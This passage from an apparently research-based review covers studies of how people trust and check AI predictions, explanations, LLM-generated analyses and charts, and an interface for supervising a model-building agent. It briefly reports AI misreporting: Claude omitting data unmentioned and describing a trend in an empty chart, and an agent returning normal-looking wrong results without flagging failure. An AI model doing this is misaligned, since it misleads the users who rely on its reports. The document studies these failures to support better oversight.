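In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 12 experts and 11 novices thinking aloud as they used SHAP charts to explore a model that predicts which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. Sessions lasted 68 minutes on average. Participants then answered ten multiple-choice questions, and the novices did slightly better, with 81% correct to the experts' 74%. Both groups were very confident, at about 6 out of 7.

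The difference is only two thirds of a question, and with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 points in the novices' favour. So the study doesn't show that novices are better, but it also gives no sign that expertise helps much.

The division into experts and novices is also doubtful. The researchers gave everyone a test of AI knowledge and set the boundary for experts at 67%. They then moved people between groups if the experience they described in an interview did not match their score. They say this was rare, but seven of the 11 novices scored above the boundary and one expert scored 45%. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so the study provides little evidence about people with decades of practice.

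The observations of how participants worked are more informative than their scores. Novices studied each chart closely, returned to it before they answered, and took what it showed as fact. Experts began with a hypothesis about the data, skimmed the charts, and often wrote their own code to check them. Experts preferred dense displays such as dependence plots. Novices preferred simple bar charts, which would not show the false ages that a dependence plot would.

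Caution sometimes led experts to the wrong conclusion. Several noticed odd patterns that came from the data or the model, but blamed SHAP and took the patterns as a reason to ignore it. Only two recognised that the charts were revealing a problem with the model. The false ages could easily produce the same mistake. An expert might see a spike at 38, decide that the chart is unreliable and go back to the accuracy figures. To find the fault, the expert would have to trust the chart enough to investigate the data.

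Both groups scored far higher than the people with SHAP charts in the 2024 experiment, who got 42%. The data and questions were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Naqvi and colleagues' participants also spent about a third of the session on the charts, while a researcher watched and asked them to explain their thinking. Some novices who at first found the dependence plots cluttered were reading them more accurately by the end. This suggests that the low scores in 2024 came partly from how briefly people looked at the charts.

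Naqvi and colleagues suggest that tools should prompt novices to check explanations against the raw data, and let experts see how the software calculated them. They also propose that experts and novices record their interpretations separately and then discuss where they disagree. A novice who is curious about a spike might then stay curious even if an expert distrusts the chart. But everyone in the study worked alone and the researchers planted no faults, so the study did not test whether such pairs would catch more faults.

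## Confidence displays and when people follow the AI

Many people who work with an automated model never review the analysis behind it. A loan officer or nurse, for example, sees one prediction at a time and decides whether to follow it. Researchers have measured calibrated trust most directly in this setting, because they know the right answer to each case and one person can judge dozens of cases in half an hour.

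### Two rates for appropriate reliance

The simplest measure of good reliance is how often people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that someone whose answer matches the correct advice may have had that answer already. They therefore ask for an answer before and after the advice, and count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. This gives two rates:

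relative AI reliance = switches to the AI / cases where the AI was right and the person was wrong

relative self-reliance = own answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

In this invented example, a person answers 40 yes-or-no questions:

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | What the person does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 20 | Keeps the answer | 20 |
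| Wrong | Right | 10 | Switches in 6 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | Keeps the answer in 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

The relative AI reliance is 6/10 and the relative self-reliance is 3/5, so both are 60%. By the simple measure, this person followed 26 of 30 pieces of correct advice, or 87%, although they already had 20 of those answers.

The advice raised the person's accuracy from 25 out of 40 (62.5%) to 29 (72.5%), but the AI alone would have scored 30 (75%), so the person would have done better by accepting all of its advice. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so this person's reliance was not appropriate.

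The two rates also show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Someone who switches in 60% of disagreements, whoever is right, will have rates of 60% and 40%, which add up to 100%. A total above 100%, such as the 120% in the example, means the person switches more often when the AI is right.

Schemmer and colleagues used these rates in an experiment with 200 people, one of whom they excluded. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The model classified 86% of reviews correctly overall, but the researchers chose eight it had got right and eight it had got wrong. Half the participants saw only the model's advice. The other half also saw the words that had influenced the model most, highlighted by a feature attribution method called LIME.

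| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept their answer when the AI was wrong | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Total of the two rates | 101.5% | 108.3% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Reported trust, 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The first group's total of 101.5% suggests that people could not recognise wrong advice, although the researchers take the group's 71.9% as a sign that they could. These participants mostly kept their own answers, switching in 30% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 28% when it was wrong.

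The highlighted words may have helped a little. People who saw them switched to correct advice more often than those who did not (p = 0.05), and kept their own correct answers about as often. But each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 7-point rise in the total could be chance. The group also did not do significantly better with the AI than without it. Reported trust was the same in both groups, so a questionnaire would not have detected any change in behavior.

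Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a model's mistakes have no pattern, nobody can pick them out case by case, and the best policy is always to follow either the person or the model, whichever is more accurate on average.

### A confidence score for each prediction

One way to help people decide when to follow a model is to show its confidence in each prediction. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this with 72 online workers and the same census data that Kaur and colleagues used. Participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each fact was shown with the number of people out of ten with that characteristic who had a high income, so participants could learn the subject as they went.

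After 20 practice cases, each participant worked through 40 more. In each, they made a prediction, saw information from the model, and chose whether to keep their answer or use the model's. A right answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents, and participants learned after each case which predictions had been right.

Half the participants saw a confidence score written as a sentence, which gave the number of times out of 10 that the model was right for similar individuals. The scores ran from 50% to 100%, and the researchers drew eight cases from each 10-point band. They had checked that the scores were accurate, so predictions with a score of 90%, for example, were right about 90% of the time.

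The confidence score affected trust as intended. Without it, people switched to the model about equally often at every confidence level. When they saw the score, they switched much more often if the model's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often if it was below 60%. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction.

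Accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model was right 75% of the time. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. An invented example with the same averages shows why better-calibrated trust did not help:

| | Model confident (half the cases) | Model unsure (half the cases) | All cases |
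|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Person alone | 78% | 52% | 65% |
| Person follows the model only when it is confident | 95% | 52% | 73.5% |
| The same, but the person gets 70% of the hard cases right | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

In the third row, the person trusts the model exactly when its confidence is high, and still does slightly worse than someone who always accepts its answer. A confidence score improves decisions only if the person has a better alternative to the model's answer when the score is low. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants an advantage by removing marital status from one version of the model and telling them it had been removed. This made no significant difference, perhaps because that model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% compared with 84%).

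The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. By a rough calculation, with 36 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only accuracy gains of about 5 points or more. But people were no better than the model on hard cases, which is a plausible reason to expect little gain.

A second experiment replaced the score with a feature attribution chart based on Shapley values. The researchers compared nine new participants, who saw the charts, with people from the first experiment who had seen the prediction alone or with a score. The charts did not affect how often people switched, at any confidence level. Accuracy did not differ significantly either, and if anything was lower with the charts.

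Nine people are too few to settle the matter, but the researchers' explanation fits what Kaur and colleagues found about how people read such charts. A reader could work out the model's confidence by adding up the bars, since a total close to zero means the model is unsure. People without training probably check whether the longest bars make sense instead. In two examples from the study, marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income, which seems sensible whether the model is almost certain or close to guessing.

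### Stated and observed accuracy

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that a model's accuracy, both the figure people were told and the accuracy they saw for themselves, generally had a larger effect on whether they followed the model than its displayed confidence did. Data leakage can inflate the reported accuracy on an AutoML results page, so it matters how much weight people give that figure.

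*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three large experiments on when people follow a model's predictions. Participants read about two people who had met at a speed dating event and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. After 20 of the 40 cases, they learned how many they and the model had each got right.

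In the first experiment, the researchers told 1,994 people that the model's accuracy in earlier testing was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or gave them no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right. Before the feedback, people who had been given a figure of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than the rest. The stated figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched before the feedback, and 1.4% after it. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

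The second experiment, with 757 people, used models that got either 55% or 100% of the cases right. After people had seen the model get only 55% right, whether the researchers had stated an accuracy of 60% or 90% no longer made a significant difference. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, the model's accuracy on the first 20 predictions varied, but the later predictions were the same for everyone. People followed the model more if it had done well earlier, whatever accuracy the researchers had stated. The stated accuracy also still had some influence when it was either 50% or 90%, even among people who had seen the model get only 55% right.

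This is reasonable. If a model gets 16 of 20 cases right, its true accuracy could be from about 56% to 94%, so a claim of 90% may well be correct and still deserves some weight. But a model that is 90% accurate would get only 11 of 20 right less than once in 10,000 attempts, so people who saw that result had good reason to stop believing the claim.

More surprisingly, people followed the 80% accurate model more after the feedback, even if the researchers had told them it was 95% accurate. Yin and colleagues think participants were comparing the model's accuracy with their own. Only 3.4% of people in the first experiment had done as well as the model, and most had not known this before the feedback. The researchers suggest that organisations ask people to make their own predictions first, so that they learn how accurate they are.

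He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies helped people understand an AI system's stated accuracy, but did not necessarily improve their reliance on the system or their results.

### Transparent models and unusual cases

Poursabzi-Sangdeh's study of 3,800 people found that seeing how a model works can make people worse at correcting its mistakes. The study also tested some remedies. In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York City, and all but one group had a model's predictions to help them. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw only its predictions, while others also saw its formula, which multiplied each fact by a fixed amount and added up the results.

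On ten ordinary apartments, people with a model were off by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, compared with $331,000 for people without one. The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's price than people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

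Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected the opposite, because anyone reading the formula could see that it added as much for a third bathroom as for the first. Seeing the formula did help people understand the model. People shown the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions to within $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 or more in the other groups. But this understanding apparently wasn't enough to make them question whether the model suited a particular apartment.

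In the third experiment, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model. Those who saw the formula were then no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who did not. The fourth experiment left out this step, but some participants saw a message that pointed out the unusual apartments. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the mistakes, but only among those who had not seen the message.

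Another possible reason the researchers suggest, besides information overload, is that people tend to stay close to the last number they have seen. In the first two experiments, participants had just guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-fact formula guessed well, which may have pulled their own estimates towards the model's high price. In the third experiment, the number in front of them was their own earlier estimate.

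Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice is therefore promising, but it doesn't always work. Participants in the hotel review experiment also answered first, yet they could hardly tell good advice from bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) notes that many methods for improving reliance on language models, including confidence messages and steps users must complete before receiving advice, still lack thorough tests with real users.

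### What explanations add

Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier experiments in which people saw feature attributions for single predictions. The attributions improved reliance in two experiments, made it worse in two, and had no effect in one. One of the harmful results comes from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which measured how often people relied on incorrect advice. In another of the five, ordinary attributions made reliance worse, but a version that changed with the model's confidence improved it.

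Other reviews and experiments are mostly discouraging. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that explanations rarely lead people to rely on the AI appropriately or help the person and the AI together outperform either alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared advice alone with advice accompanied by feature attributions, similar examples or both, and found no evidence that any of these explanations improved any form of reliance.

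*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of advice that drew on more than one type of data, and reports a positive overall result. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns that the overall result is not evidence that people became better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

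An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise without any such improvement if most of the advice is correct. Suppose 80 of 100 pieces of advice are correct. At the rates above, people would respond correctly to about 64 of the 100 without explanations and 67 with them. The score would rise because people would accept more of the correct advice, even though they would catch slightly fewer of the 20 errors.

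Jenytin's trial at Aalto University, the experiment on intensive-care forecasts described earlier, is the closest of these studies to AutoML. Its behavioural measure counts every switch to the system's answer as trust, even when the system was wrong. The measure is also imprecise, because each person judged only ten forecasts and disagreed with the system on at most eight.

People's own characteristics affected switching more clearly than the explanations did. The odds of switching were about half as high for people whose confidence in their own forecasting was one standard deviation above average, and about a third as high for people who had used AutoML before. The odds rose by about 65% for each standard deviation increase in people's general tendency to trust automation.

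With two of the three explanations, people reported slightly more trust than people who saw no explanation but were somewhat less likely to switch, after adjustment for personal characteristics. These were the counterfactual explanation and the evidence-based one, which showed the system's forecasts for earlier days. None of these differences was statistically significant. Jenytin suggests that trust and switching differed in opposite directions partly because the questionnaire measured trust in the system in general, while each switch concerned a single forecast.

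*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a more recent study, found a closer link between how much people said they trusted a language model and how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.43, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following the advice. Trust tended to be lower among people who made more use of the underlying evidence and higher among those who made more use of the model's explanations. The study doesn't show which came first, but one participant's account suggests that doubt led to checking: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

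A language model's fluent explanations can also affect how confident people are in its answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) gave people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were, and more so when the explanations were longer. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. As in Zhang's experiment, people used information about the model's confidence when they could read it directly.

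### From single predictions to whole analyses

These results apply only partly to someone who has to accept or reject a whole automated analysis. The two reliance rates can be calculated only if the person first gives an answer without the AI's help. People can do this when judging whether a review is fake, but they cannot work out a predictive model in their head before opening an AutoML results page. The nearest equivalent, which none of these experiments tested, would be to write down beforehand how accurate a sound model should be and which columns should matter most. The leaked drug column from the earlier example would then stand out in the chart of important inputs.

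Confidence scores carry over less well, because they come from the same data as the model. Suppose a model has learned to rely on the leaked drug column. In testing, it might report 95% confidence and be right 95% of the time, so it would pass the kind of check Zhang and colleagues ran. In the clinic, where nobody has prescribed the drug yet, its confidence would no longer match its accuracy. A user who had learned to follow the model when its confidence was high would then follow wrong predictions. An uncertainty interval around the AUC would not reveal the problem either, because it reflects the number of test cases and assumes the test is sound.

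In another respect, the single-prediction experiments may be too pessimistic. Zhang's participants learned about incomes from the same table as the model, so they had little to add when its confidence was low. A doctor who reviews an analysis of hospital data may know facts that the software lacks, such as when each drug is prescribed and how staff fill in the records. Psychologists call a similar situation the broken leg problem. A model may predict people's weekly cinema visits very well, but anyone who knows that someone has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction for that person. In the apartment experiments, everyone could see the number of bathrooms and the size of the apartment. The results suggest that having such knowledge is not enough, but that a warning about unusual cases can help people use it.

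The finding that probably carries over best to automated machine learning is that people revise their trust when they see how a model performs. Once an automated model is in use, a display could show its accuracy on new cases beside its test accuracy. Yin's participants largely stopped relying on the stated accuracy when it was far from what they observed, and serious data leakage would produce a large gap. But they received feedback within minutes, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Smaller gaps also take many cases to detect. If a model with a stated accuracy of 90% is actually 80% accurate, it takes about 85 cases to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

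## How people check analyses and charts made by language models

A language-model agent that answers a question about a table usually returns a written explanation, the code it ran, some tables and often a chart. As with AutoML, the reviewer has to judge a whole analysis, but has more places to look for a mistake.

### Analysts checking an intern's work

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 employees of a large software company check analyses by Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool that let ChatGPT write and run Python. All had experience with data analysis, but 13 were at most "somewhat comfortable" with programming. The researchers asked participants to imagine that an intern had given the AI a dataset and a question, and wasn't sure whether the answer was right.

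The errors were real mistakes by the AI, so the researchers selected faults instead of planting them. They tried 660 questions on GPT-4, passed 50 of its failures to Code Interpreter, and chose from the 22 that it also got wrong. The final set had eight faulty analyses and two sound ones. All the code ran normally, and the wrong answers looked plausible:

| Question | The AI's mistake |
|---|---|
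| How many items bought in November did customers return? | Counted units, not distinct products |
| Which five Nivea products have the highest ratings? | Missed the products listed under "Nivea Men" |
| Which hotels rank worse this year than in 2021? | Read a column of yes-or-no flags for 2021 as the 2021 ranking |
| What percentage of shows is in each language, by genre? | Divided by the wrong totals |

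Participants could read the AI's explanation, open its code, and sort or filter the table each step produced. Each table also had a summary with a small chart of every column. Each person checked one to four analyses, for a total of 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty analyses.

In 41 of the 52 checks, people started with the AI's procedure. They read the explanation or the code and glanced at the data to support their reading. Once they suspected a problem, they often turned to the data. After realising that the AI had ignored Nivea Men, one person filtered the original table to see which products were missing. Others relied on general knowledge. One noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films, and another thought that 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot".

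Gu and colleagues don't report a detection rate, but their appendix lists the steps of every check. By a count from that list, people noticed a possible issue in 28 of the 39 faulty analyses (72%) and in 6 of the 13 sound ones (46%). With so few checks, the gap could be due to chance. Someone who notices a possible issue may also still accept the analysis after looking further. The participants were probably more alert than they would be at work, because the researchers had warned them about possible problems and included an error in the tutorial.

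Some checks gave false reassurance. A finance manager checked whether the percentages for each genre added up to 100. They did, because the AI had divided by the genre totals when it should have divided by the language totals. The researchers did not record the manager noticing any issue. A program manager used the AI's explanation and code to calculate how many items should have been returned, got the same wrong number and accepted it.

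People noticed errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. In the hotel analysis, the AI wrote that it assumed the column held the 2021 ranking, and five of the six people who checked this analysis noticed an issue. Two of the four people who checked the analysis of returned items noticed an issue.

Five people said they liked the summary charts, but three had little trust in the data displays because they didn't know how the software had made them. One person called the summaries "kind of useless". Ordinary software drew these charts by fixed rules, so the drawing was reliable, but the AI's code produced some of the tables behind them. The study didn't test charts that the AI had designed.

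People who cannot see the code and data have less evidence for checking an analysis. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals written descriptions of eight analyses by the language model Llama 3.1. A highlighted note warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three people who did best received a bonus. Participants still did not catch any of the flaws consistently. For example, five of the ten noticed that the AI had tested only $1,000 when it was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200.

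In a second survey, Virk and Liu divided the descriptions into clearly marked steps, and eight of nine people noticed the untested prices. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed them. The clearer layout did not greatly change how often people noticed any other flaw. Every analysis had at least one flaw, so the surveys can't measure how often people report flaws in a sound analysis.

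One participant, a chief marketing officer, complained that there was "no data or illustration to back up the results". A chart would have resolved this complaint even if the analysis were wrong.

### Novices who make charts with ChatGPT

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied people who did get charts. The 20 participants were aged 18 to 30, mostly students, and had no training or experience in data visualisation. Each received a table about films or cars and used ChatGPT to do three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres perform best. There was no time limit. After each task, participants wrote down three to five findings and rated their confidence. Three researchers then reviewed all 60 conversations and the 178 charts ChatGPT had made.

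In their messages to ChatGPT, only three participants tried to verify the data, once each, by asking about its equations or how it had combined the figures. This count would miss anyone who silently compared a chart with the table. But in interviews, several people said they left checking to ChatGPT or assumed that its output was reliable. Others were sceptical but still didn't check, including one who said that ChatGPT can "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong".

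Participants gave two main reasons for trusting ChatGPT. Seven said it did what they asked, and eight said its charts looked clear. Neither is good evidence that an analysis is right, because a system that follows instructions will also follow bad ones, and a clear chart can show the wrong numbers. One person who called the charts "very understandable, clear and easy to understand" had received charts with an average of 2.4 design flaws each.

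The researchers judged 22 of the charts unusable and another 20 barely usable. ChatGPT did not identify any of these 42 as a problem, although it often suggested optional improvements. When participants noticed that a chart was too cluttered and asked ChatGPT to fix it, 11 of 16 attempts failed.

Participants nevertheless made few factual mistakes. They wrote down 11 incorrect findings, about 4% to 6% of the 180 to 300 they must have recorded. They copied none of the 11 from ChatGPT, and ten came from charts with design problems, so most of these errors were probably misreadings. But the tables were simple and familiar, and a factually correct finding can still mislead.

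Two participants, for example, made almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings over the years, but saw opposite trends because ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average for one and the yearly total for the other. These figures can easily move in opposite directions when the number of films changes. If a studio makes 10 films at an average of $50 million one year and 30 films at an average of $30 million the next, the average budget falls by 40% while the total rises from $500 million to $900 million. Both charts would be accurate, but a reader who doesn't know which figure ChatGPT chose could draw the wrong conclusion about whether films are becoming cheaper.

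Participants who took more control did not clearly get better charts. In 37 of the sessions, participants specified parts of the chart's design or questioned the output, and in the other 23 they left these decisions to ChatGPT. The two groups had similar numbers of design flaws per chart, but all the unusable charts came from the first group, often because participants had asked for something unworkable.

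The researchers also sent the opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose charts had fewer design flaws than ChatGPT's. But Claude sometimes left out data without mentioning it, and once described a "strong downward slope" in an empty chart that had failed to load.

### What practitioners say they check

People who make charts for a living are more careful, at least by their own account. For *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 members of the Data Visualization Society, an international professional community, in September and October 2025. Most said they didn't fully trust language models. They mentioned these ways of checking the results:

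| Check | People who mentioned it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 |
| Spot checks of a few data points | 5 |
| Comparing descriptive statistics, such as the minimum and maximum | 5 |
| Running the code | 4 |
| Comparing the result with the raw data | 3 |
| Asking the same or another language model to check | 3 |
| Reading the code | 2 |
| Comparing the result with trusted outside sources | 2 |
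| Asking for different charts of the same data | 2 |

The figures suggest that the most common check is simply to look at the result, which one participant called "the sniff test". They don't measure how often each check finds a mistake. One person could mention several checks, and someone who didn't mention a check may still use it.

Another participant described a weakness in that check. The most common problem was code that ran but gave slightly wrong results, for example by "grouping data incorrectly", and these results usually "look very fine at first glance". Reading the code would sometimes help, but chat programs often show only the finished chart, and some practitioners work in Excel or Tableau and can't read code.

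### How a chart inherits an error

A chart can help a reviewer find mistakes in data that someone else prepared, like the false ages in the census study. It is less useful when the same system prepared the data and drew the chart, because an error in the preparation passes into the chart and looks normal there.

Suppose a shop wants to compare sales in two regions. One table lists five orders, and another lists each customer's region. An agent joins them by customer number so that every order has a region. But the customer who placed a $200 order appears twice in the customer table, because someone entered a new phone number as a second row. The join matches the order to both rows, so the order appears twice in the joined table.

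| | Original five orders | After the join |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in the North | $200, $250 | $200, $200, $250 |
| Orders in the South | $100, $150, $300 | $100, $150, $300 |
| Total for the North | $450 | $650 |
| Total for the South | $550 | $550 |
| Smallest and largest order | $100 and $300 | $100 and $300 |
| Median order | $200 | $200 |
| Average order | $200 | $200 |
| Number of rows | 5 | 6 |
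| Total sales | $1,000 | $1,200 |

A bar chart of the joined table would show the North ahead by $100, although the South sold $100 more. The bars would match the table, and nothing about the chart would look odd.

Most of the practitioners' checks would also miss the error. A spot check of any row would find a real order with the right amount and region. The smallest, largest, median and average orders are all unchanged. They match exactly because of the amounts in this example, but duplicated rows often change averages much less than totals. Someone reading the code would see an ordinary join, which is correct as long as each customer appears only once. Running the code again would give the same answer. A pie chart would show the North with 54% of sales instead of the correct 45%.

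Two simple checks would reveal the problem. The joined table has six rows but there were only five orders, and the bars add up to $1,200 although the shop sold $1,000 of goods. Both checks need figures from before the join, which the chart doesn't show. If the agent then trained a model on the joined table, the duplicate could also cause data leakage.

Agents make mistakes of this kind. In an example from *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without specifying which rows belonged together, so it paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table with 25 rows. In another case, a join silently dropped a whole year of data.

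Yan and colleagues also examined the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 test tasks. It scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those (70%) it returned a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. The tests used only one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the rate may be quite different with other models.

### Interactive charts linked to an agent's findings

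Linking each finding in an agent's report to a chart that readers can explore can make the report easier to check. Lu, Shin and colleagues built an agent that does this in *Beyond Pixels* (2026). Readers can zoom in, hide lines or select points, then ask about what they have selected. The agent can look up exact values in the chart's specification, the file of data and settings that the software uses to draw the chart, so it doesn't have to estimate them from the picture.

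Twelve researchers with data analysis experience tried this agent and a version that saw charts only as pictures. They used both to explore 3.86 million taxi rides in New York, without knowing which was which. Eleven preferred the agent with access to the specification. Participants then rated the agent they had preferred from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| It correctly identified the region I had selected | 4.9 |
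| It cited correct numbers from the chart | 4.5 |
| Visible evidence in the charts supported its claims | 4.4 |
| The interactive charts helped me verify its claims | 4.2 |
| It found patterns I had not noticed | 3.4 |

The preference is clear even with 12 people, and the rating of 4.2 shows that they found the charts helpful for checking. The rating doesn't show that they caught more mistakes, because the researchers planted no false findings and reported no detection rate. Participants didn't rate the agent they liked less, so the 4.2 can't be compared with anything.

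The design limits which mistakes readers could catch, because the agent looks up values in the specification of its own chart, which contains the data after preparation. In the shop example, selecting the North's bar would confirm that its value is exactly $650. The agent's wrong claim that the North sold more would match the chart, so a reader who checked it would become more confident in it. Interactive charts can still expose cases where the agent misreads or misquotes its own chart, as in Claude's description of the empty one.

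### Checks that don't depend on the same analysis

Lee and colleagues recommend showing a second view of the data that the software derives independently, such as summary figures calculated directly from the source. They warn that two views can agree and both be wrong if they share an intermediate step. For the shop, a useful display would put the chart's $1,200 next to the $1,000 in the original order table. Lee and colleagues have not tested whether novices would notice the difference or know what it meant.

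*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested how people verify AI-generated answers to questions about documents. Explanations written by a language model made people rely on the answers more and made them worse at detecting wrong ones, unlike passages retrieved from the document. A retrieved passage is evidence from outside the answer, while a fluent explanation may only repeat the answer's mistake. The study used text, but this reasoning may well apply to charts too.

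Asking a model to look for faults in the data has had mixed results. Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization*, planted five faults in a table of 100 emergency calls and gave GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the table and a chart made from it. All four found a missing value. GPT-5 also noticed that two columns gave different times for the same call and that the same coordinates belonged to different places, but the other three models missed both faults without hints. Dividing the work among five agents did not consistently help. In one case, an agent tried to repair a damaged postcode by deleting the whole row, which would have lowered the counts in any chart, but another agent caught the deletion. The experiment had only one example of each fault, and newer models may do better.

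Software can run some checks automatically, without relying on a person or a language model to notice a problem. Yan and colleagues' system, RADAR, records the inputs and results of each step and stops certain suspicious operations before they run. It rejected the join of the two rankings and made the agent specify how the rows should match. On the same 1,054 tasks, RADAR returned 289 wrong results that looked normal, while DS-STAR returned 405. The rule that rejected the rankings join would not stop the shop's join, which does specify how to match the rows, but RADAR would still record that the result had six rows.

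The improvement varied widely by type of error. Mistakes in transforming data, such as faulty joins, fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, while mistakes in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can count rows before and after a join, but whether "Nivea" should include Nivea Men, or a count of returned items should mean distinct products, depends on what the person asking the question had in mind.

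## Interfaces for supervising an agent that builds models

An agent that builds a predictive model cleans the data, creates new columns, trains and tests the model and writes a report. Its log mixes code, error messages and notes, and few people would read all of it. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that summarises this log while the agent is still working and attaches warnings to steps that look suspicious. The paper compares the program with the plain log and with another set of summaries.

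### How MUSE works

The agent in their study is a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with instructions for seven stages. It studies the task, looks for problems in the data, cleans the data, explores it, creates new columns, trains one or two models and writes a final report. After each stage it prints a marker, and MUSE divides the log at these markers. A language model then describes every stage at five levels of detail. For a cleaning stage, the levels might look like this:

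| Level | What the user sees | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Title | Data cleaning |
| 2 | Short summary | Filled the gaps in one column and removed duplicate rows |
| 3 | List of sub-steps | Count missing values, fill them, remove duplicates, save |
| 4 | Detailed actions | Fill "distance" with its median, save the cleaned table |
| 5 | Full record | The code, the commands and their output |

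Users move between the levels with a slider.

MUSE also has a language model compare each finished stage with a list of 20 warning signs. Thirteen concern the data and the testing, such as joining tables without checking how the rows match. The other seven concern the agent's conduct, such as announcing one plan and carrying out another. The model is instructed to raise a warning only if the log or the code contains concrete evidence.

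MUSE shows each warning on the stage it concerns. The user can ask for the reason, which comes with a link to the relevant file, or choose one of several suggested repairs. If the user chooses a repair, the agent redoes that stage and all later ones. The user can also highlight a result and pick from a few suggested checks. MUSE runs the chosen check in a separate script that leaves the agent's work unchanged.

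Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented sales manager who wants to forecast demand. The manager highlights the model's R² of 0.93 (the share of the variation in sales that the model accounts for) and chooses to have a script recalculate it, because that looks like the fastest check. The script returns the same figure, which reassures the manager. But this only confirms that the agent did the arithmetic correctly. If a column in the table contained information about future sales, the original and recalculated scores would be equally inflated.

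### Two models in half an hour each

The experiment had 15 participants from fields such as finance, physics and education, with five people using each display. Each person had 30 minutes for each of two modelling tasks, such as predicting which customers would cancel a phone contract. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 for one task and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 for the other. A task counted as a success if the pipeline ran and the researchers found no mistakes in how the agent had prepared the data, chosen the model, and trained and tested it.

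One group saw the plain log, another used MUSE, and the third used a display modelled on the tool in *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which summarises agents' work in three layers. Chen and colleagues added warnings from MUSE's detector to this display, but no buttons for checking or repairing a step. To fix a problem, people in the third group had to find the relevant code themselves and write their own instructions.

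| | Plain log | DiLLS with warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26.2 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 17.0 minutes |
| Warnings raised | None shown | 39 | 36 |
| Warnings fixed, on average | | 0.8 | 2.8 |

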